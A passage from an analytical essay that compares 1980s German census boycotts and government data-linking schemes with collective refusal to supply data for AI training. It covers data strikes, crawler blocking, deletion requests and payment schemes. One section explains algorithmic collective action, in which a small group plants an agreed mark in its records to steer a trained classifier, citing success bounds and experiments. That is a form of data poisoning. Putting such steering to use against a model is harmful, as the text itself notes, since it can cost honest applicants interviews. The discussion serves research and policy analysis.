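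The D.C. Circuit also refused to suspend the ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, so the government may use the expanded system while the appeal continues. Three justices dissented. In *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*, Knutson (2026) reports Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's view that harm to even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government. The Court did not decide whether the system is lawful.

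Texas flagged 2,724 registered voters as potential noncitizens, and county officials later confirmed that at least 578, or 21 per cent, were citizens. Social Security records can be out of date for people who became citizens after receiving their number. The software may match the right person and still return the wrong citizenship status, so a better identifier would not solve this problem.

The Supreme Court had earlier intervened similarly for DOGE, a body President Trump created to look for waste and fraud in government. Particle.news' *Supreme Court Allows Trump's DOGE to Tap Social Security Data* describes an unsigned order, issued over three dissents, that let DOGE staff into Social Security systems containing medical histories and other personal data. The German judges, by contrast, stopped the 1983 census before deciding whether it was lawful.

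The five questions give these answers for the systems:

| Question | German identification number | SyRI | IRS addresses | Expanded SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the data for? | Each register's own task | Taxes, benefits, insurance and more | Paying tax | Social Security and immigration |
| Who receives it? | Offices providing a service | Project partners, with reports to police on request | Immigration officials | State officials, including election offices |
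| Can it harm the person? | Yes, an office may refuse a claim | Yes, through a fraud investigation | Yes, through immigration enforcement | Yes, through loss of voter registration |
| What links it? | Tax number | Citizen number and address | Mostly name and taxpayer number | Social Security number |
| Who checks? | An intermediary, and people themselves online | No independent body beforehand | Courts, after the release | Courts, after the first searches |
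| Status | Taking effect in stages | Stopped in 2020 | Injunction upheld | Running during the appeal |

### How the safeguards fail in practice

A government can name the recipients of people's data and still mislead them about who may see it. In the Netherlands, a model letter for residents of a SyRI neighbourhood promised that only the cooperating bodies would have access to their data. Yet the law let the minister send risk reports, which included data from the system, to the police and prosecutors on request. The list of project partners therefore didn't cover everyone who could receive the data.

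Governments often add new uses for personal data one at a time. In 2005, before SyRI, a Dutch project compared water consumption in 65 municipalities with benefit claimants' declared living arrangements. People had supplied their meter readings to pay for water, and officials used them to guess who lived with whom. In Germany, the tax number spread from tax offices to employers, health and pension insurers, banks and insurance companies before the 2021 law added the registers. Each extension may have had a sensible reason, but each also made files easier to join. An assessor should therefore ask who already stores an identifier, as well as who would receive it under a new plan.

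Promises that data will not harm anyone fail when officials have no power to keep them. The plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case say that the IRS abandoned decades of assurances to taxpayers. The government replies that under the statute the agency "shall disclose" an address after a valid request, as Thomson Reuters reported in *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. If that reading is right, no tax official could have guaranteed immigrants that their addresses would stay with the IRS. The 1983 Census Act's ban on measures against individuals had the same weakness. A reliable promise must also bind the office that receives the data, or prevent that office from getting the data in a usable form.

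### A census that asks almost nobody

A register-based census spares people most of what the boycotters resisted, such as letting a neighbour see their answers or risking a fine for refusing a long form. But it depends on linking official records, which the Constitutional Court in 1983 considered hardly less intrusive than a full count.

Once a state has linked its registers to provide services, using them for a census adds a smaller intrusion. That helps explain why the Court could uphold the register-based census of 2011 in its 2018 ruling. The risk is that each accepted use makes the next one look minor. A legislature can avoid this by assessing the whole system of linked registers, not just the latest addition.

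Sending corrected records back to the registers would repeat the fault of § 9(1). Residents also see no form, so they lose a chance to notice mistakes in the register, which may then pass into the count.

Deleting names and identification numbers protects the statistical office's own file, but the registers keep the common number, which could still be used to link them after the census.

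## Organising a refusal to supply data to AI

A register-based census leaves residents with almost nothing to refuse, and AI training on web text leaves people with little more. Some people have still tried to keep their data from AI developers. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for putting pressure on technology companies, calls this a data strike, in which people withhold or delete data so that an organisation has less of it to train and run its systems. The census boycotts depended on conditions that AI training only partly reproduces, so they are only a partial model for a data strike.

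### What the boycotters had to work with

The boycotters knew the census date months ahead, so hundreds of independent groups could prepare for the same few weeks. AI developers collect text all year and keep training new models, so refusers have more than one chance. Publishers meeting in London in January 2026 heard that it was "never too late" to start blocking, because chatbots keep fetching pages to stay current (Tobitt 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*). But it is hard to get thousands of people to act together without a deadline. The nearest thing to a census day is an announcement like Meta's, which gave users a start date for training on their public posts.

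In the German census, every household had a form it could withhold. But text about a person mostly sits on websites that somebody else runs, and even the people who run them have no single way to refuse. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, refers to thirteen recommended techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), many artists and writers lack the technical knowledge or the control over their own sites to use these techniques, and some crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) ignore the request anyway.

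Counting refusers is easier than it was in 1987, at least for websites, because operators post their instructions to crawlers in a public file, robots.txt. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that the number of sites with rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, went from zero to almost 125,000 in August 2023 and reached 578,000 by November. However, this is a count of sites, and one site may hold the words of a million people. When a Facebook user sends an objection to Meta, only Meta receives it, so campaigners cannot add it to a public total.

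The boycotters of 1983 also had a court case under way, and it was the court that stopped the census. There are many lawsuits over AI training, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions class actions already in progress. But the judges in Cologne let Meta go ahead with training, and a claimant who wins after training cannot have the data fully removed from the model.

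The last condition was that the state needed nearly everyone, whereas an AI developer depends far less on any given person. A refusal that fails to stop one collection of data can still affect the next. Frohman writes in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's yearbook that 30 per cent of the Dutch population refused to return their forms in 1971 (a figure high enough to need checking against a second source). The Dutch government then struggled to devise adequate privacy protection and postponed the 1981 census indefinitely.

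### What a missing 2 per cent does

Countries use census figures to share out votes and money. If every town's count fell by 2 per cent, the shares would stay the same, so a boycott distorts the shares only when refusal is uneven. The 1987 boycott was strongest in the big cities, which would have lost federal money if officials had been unable to fill the gaps from the population register.

Losing a little of its training data makes a model perform slightly worse. Error is often proportional to *N* to the power of −β, where *N* is the amount of training data and β is a constant, so losing a random share *s* of the data multiplies the error by (1 − *s*) to the power of −β. If β is 0.2, losing 2 per cent of the data multiplies the error by 0.98 to the power of −0.2, or about 1.004, a rise of 0.4 per cent that few users would notice.

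The exponent of 0.2 is an assumption, and the value differs between systems. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) trained a program to recognise objects in 25,000 pictures, then removed 9,000 of them (36 per cent) in steps, retraining it each time. When they removed pictures at random, accuracy fell from about 88 to 83.2 per cent. The error therefore rose from about 12 to 16.8 per cent, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.75. That probably overstates the effect on a large language model, because this program had few pictures to learn from and the removed ones were not replaced.

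| Share of data withheld at random | Rise in error if β = 0.1 | If β = 0.2 | If β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| 36% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 40% |

*Data Leverage* suggests that organisers use such curves to set a recruitment target. At an exponent of 0.2, they would have to withhold 38 per cent of all the data to raise the error by a tenth. No German boycott of the 1980s came near that share. The developer could also buy or collect other text in the meantime.

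The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which data goes missing. Cianfarani and Cohen also removed the pictures that contributed most to accuracy, which left it at 81.6 per cent, only slightly worse than with random removal. When they recalculated after every round which remaining pictures were most valuable, accuracy dropped to 62.7 per cent. Strikers could hardly copy this, because it requires knowing the entire training set. A version that had access only to similar pictures did less damage than random removal.

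A small group has more influence if it holds most of the text on some subject. Suppose a local history society owns 80 per cent of everything written in a certain dialect, ten million tokens in all. That is less than a millionth of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and withdrawing it would not measurably change the model's overall error. But if the same curve holds for the dialect alone, with β at 0.2, the withdrawal would raise the model's error on the dialect by 38 per cent.

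*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) shows how much a few texts can matter to a language model on a narrow subject, though it concerns adding text rather than withholding it. It examines 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add accurate, sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about companies and politicians. The researchers further trained a small language model on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, five times in different orders. Each time, the ten texts that most influenced the model's handling of animal welfare questions all came from the volunteers. On other questions about the same companies and people, the volunteers' texts were no more influential than chance would predict.

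The study's results are more limited than its title suggests. Half of the added training text came from the volunteers, whereas in a full training set their edits would be mixed with trillions of other words. The study also measured how well the model predicts text, which Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as what a chatbot tells people. The study does support the narrower point that a group's influence depends on its share of the text about its subject.

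### Objecting one person at a time

European users can object to training on their posts, within the limits the Cologne case exposed. For an organiser, individual objections have the same weakness as the hard refusals of 1987, because each person acts alone. Some companies have also changed their terms so that people must accept training to keep using the service, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

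Timing can also work against an individual. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a hypothetical company that lets people test a model and request deletion before it publishes the parameters. Bob sees that the model does not repeat his details, so he does not request deletion. The company deletes other people's data and publishes the resulting model, which does repeat Bob's details, and he can no longer do anything about it. Earlier experiments did find that removing the most exposed records from a model left others newly exposed. A fixed date therefore helps a campaign but hurts a person who wants to wait and see.

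Cianfarani and Cohen proved that, in some cases in a simplified setting, the best coordinated group can do about one and a half times as much damage to a model by requesting deletion as the best uncoordinated group. Their example is a guild of romance authors that votes on whether all its members will request deletion. However, deleting data from a finished model does not yet work at scale. When they tested one method that avoids retraining, the model's accuracy barely fell after 9,000 removals. A strike would then have little effect, but the method would suit someone who only wanted their own data gone, provided that it really removed the data.

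### Blocking crawlers

Website operators have gone further than individuals in withholding data from AI. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented the first wave of their refusals. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a widely used training set, became fully off limits between 2023 and 2024.

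*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot completely in September 2025, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. News sites block crawlers most often. Tobitt reports that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler.

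Blocking keeps some crawlers out. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, the share of sites that OpenAI's GPTBot reached fell from 35.46 to 28.97 per cent in a year while more customers blocked it. A robots.txt file is only a request, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, obeyed it. They also point out that if a site blocks a company's training crawler but admits the one that fetches pages for users' questions, the site's text can enter a chat, and the company may train on that chat.

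Developers also have older copies of web pages, much as the census offices had the civil register. Common Crawl has been collecting pages since 2008, and the training set FineWeb-Edu is filtered from its archive for educational quality. More than a fifth of FineWeb-Edu's text from before 2024 comes from sites that by August 2025 had blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. A block withholds only new text, so its effect grows slowly as the old copies go out of date.

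A website's operator decides for everybody on the site whether to block crawlers. A newspaper that blocks crawlers also protects the people it reports on, but it can change its mind without asking them. The *Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* used blocking to get paid for their content. They allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others because they have signed licensing agreements.

### Bargaining and suing

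A group that can withdraw its data together can ask for something in return. What it asks for matters, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a mathematical model of a platform, such as a stock photo site, where two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures at a common price. The platform also sells AI-generated pictures that depend on their work.

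If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator stays only as long as her sales cover her costs. If she left, the platform would lose her data, so it prices creators' pictures to keep her in business. If the platform has to share its AI revenue, she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of creators' pictures, and her customers move to the AI. Both creators earn more, but buyers are worse off and the weaker creator loses her audience.

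The result assumes that the platform's AI cannot earn money without these creators. That may be true of a specialised picture service, but a general chatbot could lose almost any two authors and still earn money, so those authors would have no such threat to give up in exchange for payment. The result is still a useful warning to organisers who have not agreed on whether they want income or a say in how a company uses their work. It is of little use to people concerned about privacy, because payment does not remove their address from an AI model.

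Lawsuits need fewer participants than strikes. The consumer centre's case against Meta needed no mass membership, and GEMA sued over nine songs. But GEMA could act because songwriters had long ago assigned it their rights. People who only appear in training text have no comparable body, and *A Human-Centric Framework* predicts that collective action over data will be as hard to organise as labour rights were.

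### Altering one's own data

The false answers of 1987 also have a counterpart. People can change the data they supply so that a model learns something other than what the company intended. Zhang and colleagues looked for such actions in 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI. Of 3,312 posts about some action against AI, only 4.6 per cent concerned feeding false material to models. Far more concerned programs that slightly alter pictures in order to mislead the models that train on them. (The search relied on the names of known tools, so it missed most posts about simply opting out.)

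Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, founded the theory. A company trains a program to sort records into categories. A share α of the people in the data form a collective and change their own records in an agreed way. The company cannot tell them apart and learns from the mixture

P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ stands for ordinary records and P\* for the altered ones. The collective wants the program to connect a distinctive mark with a category of its choice, so that, for instance, it recommends any CV with the mark for programming jobs. Success, S, is the chance that an ordinary record lands in the chosen category once it has the mark. If the company's program always picks the likeliest category, then

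S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ.

Here ξ is the frequency of the mark in ordinary records, and Δ, at most 1, measures how strongly those records favour some other category. Among records with the mark, the collective's are all in its chosen category and have weight α, while ordinary ones may be in other categories and have weight 1 − α. The collective loses only where the ordinary records outweigh its own, and there are few such cases if the mark is rare.

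In the worst case, Δ = 1, if the mark appears in one ordinary record in a thousand, a collective of 1 per cent succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, since 99 × 0.001 is about 0.1. A collective of 0.1 per cent has practically no guarantee of success. If the mark appears in only one ordinary record in 100,000, a collective of 0.01 per cent is enough to guarantee the same 90 per cent success rate.

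Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers, with more than 2,000 training runs. When members changed both the text and the skill listed, the collective reliably steered the program with under 0.5 per cent of the training data (fewer than 125 CVs). When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the CVs in the chosen category, and even then could not reliably make that category the program's first choice.

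By comparison, withholding 0.5 per cent of the data at random would raise the error by 0.1 per cent if β is 0.2. A coordinated signal therefore has a much stronger effect than withholding data, but a different one, because it changes one response of the program and leaves the members' data with the company.

Later research makes success look harder. *Sync or Sink* (2025) gives bounds on the success of groups whose members follow the plan imperfectly, and cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, similar groups organise shared resources better. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses several groups acting on one system and finds that the outcome depends on how well their goals agree as well as on their size. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), lets each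 group estimate its chances while knowing only part of what the others are doing. The 1987 movement, with its many independent groups and no agreement on what a boycott was, would have done badly by all these criteria.

Differential privacy also weakens a collective, because it limits how much each member's data can influence the model. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) showed this in theory and in experiments in *Crowding Out The Noise*. A company that trained this way would protect its users' privacy better but give them less power over the model.

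Hardt and colleagues also explain why such groups rarely form by themselves. If joining carries a burden *c* and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, a self-interested person gains from joining only if S is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). If the burden is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already be succeeding more than 40 per cent of the time. The Greens' plan to pile up unanswered forms in public was an attempt to get past such a threshold.

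Altering data is as invisible a protest as the cheating line of 1987, and it may also hurt other people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that music listeners could steer recommendations by coordinating their playlists, with little effect on what other users heard. The harm may be greater when a program sorts job applicants, because a false skill on one CV may deprive an honest applicant of an interview, and altering medical data would be worse still.

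### Who bears the cost of refusing

Refusal can distort the AI models that other people still use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise found fewer rules against AI crawlers on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) sets out a model in which the best publishers leave first, because they have other ways to earn money, and the remaining text gets worse.

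There are signs of this in FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. The share of its text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in the 2025 one, though the comparison cannot show that blocking caused the fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general decline in educational quality. The share of text that passed the educational threshold rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since. Developers choose and weight their sources, so they can correct a shortage of good reporting by paying for more.

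Refusing to supply data can be riskier for a minority. A model trained on little text in a dialect will serve its speakers badly, and developers may not think this worth paying to fix. The speakers could do better by offering their texts together on their own conditions, such as having names removed first.

The burden of refusal also falls most heavily on those who refuse. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about three-quarters of the publishers studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, and large publishers that blocked AI crawlers got less traffic than they would have without blocking. Competitors that allow the crawlers may gain those readers. In 1987 the refusers paid the fines, while everyone would have shared any gain in privacy. Organisers can reduce the burden on each refuser by making refusal easy and common. Refusing takes less courage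 when many others do it, and by July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The objection about public-interest research is the hardest to answer. Common Crawl's archive is open to universities as well as companies, and 41.3 per cent of the sites that IPTC checks block its crawler. If a newspaper leaves the archive, a large company can buy a licence from it, but a doctoral student cannot. Refusers can reply that they do not object to research, just as the Greens did not object to planning in 1983, and that the judges that year let scientists have records they withheld from town halls. Websites can likewise admit research crawlers and block commercial ones, but admitting Common Crawl also supplies companies, because anyone may train on what it collects. To help researchers without supplying companies, a site would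 have to give researchers the text directly, under a contract that forbids them to pass it on.
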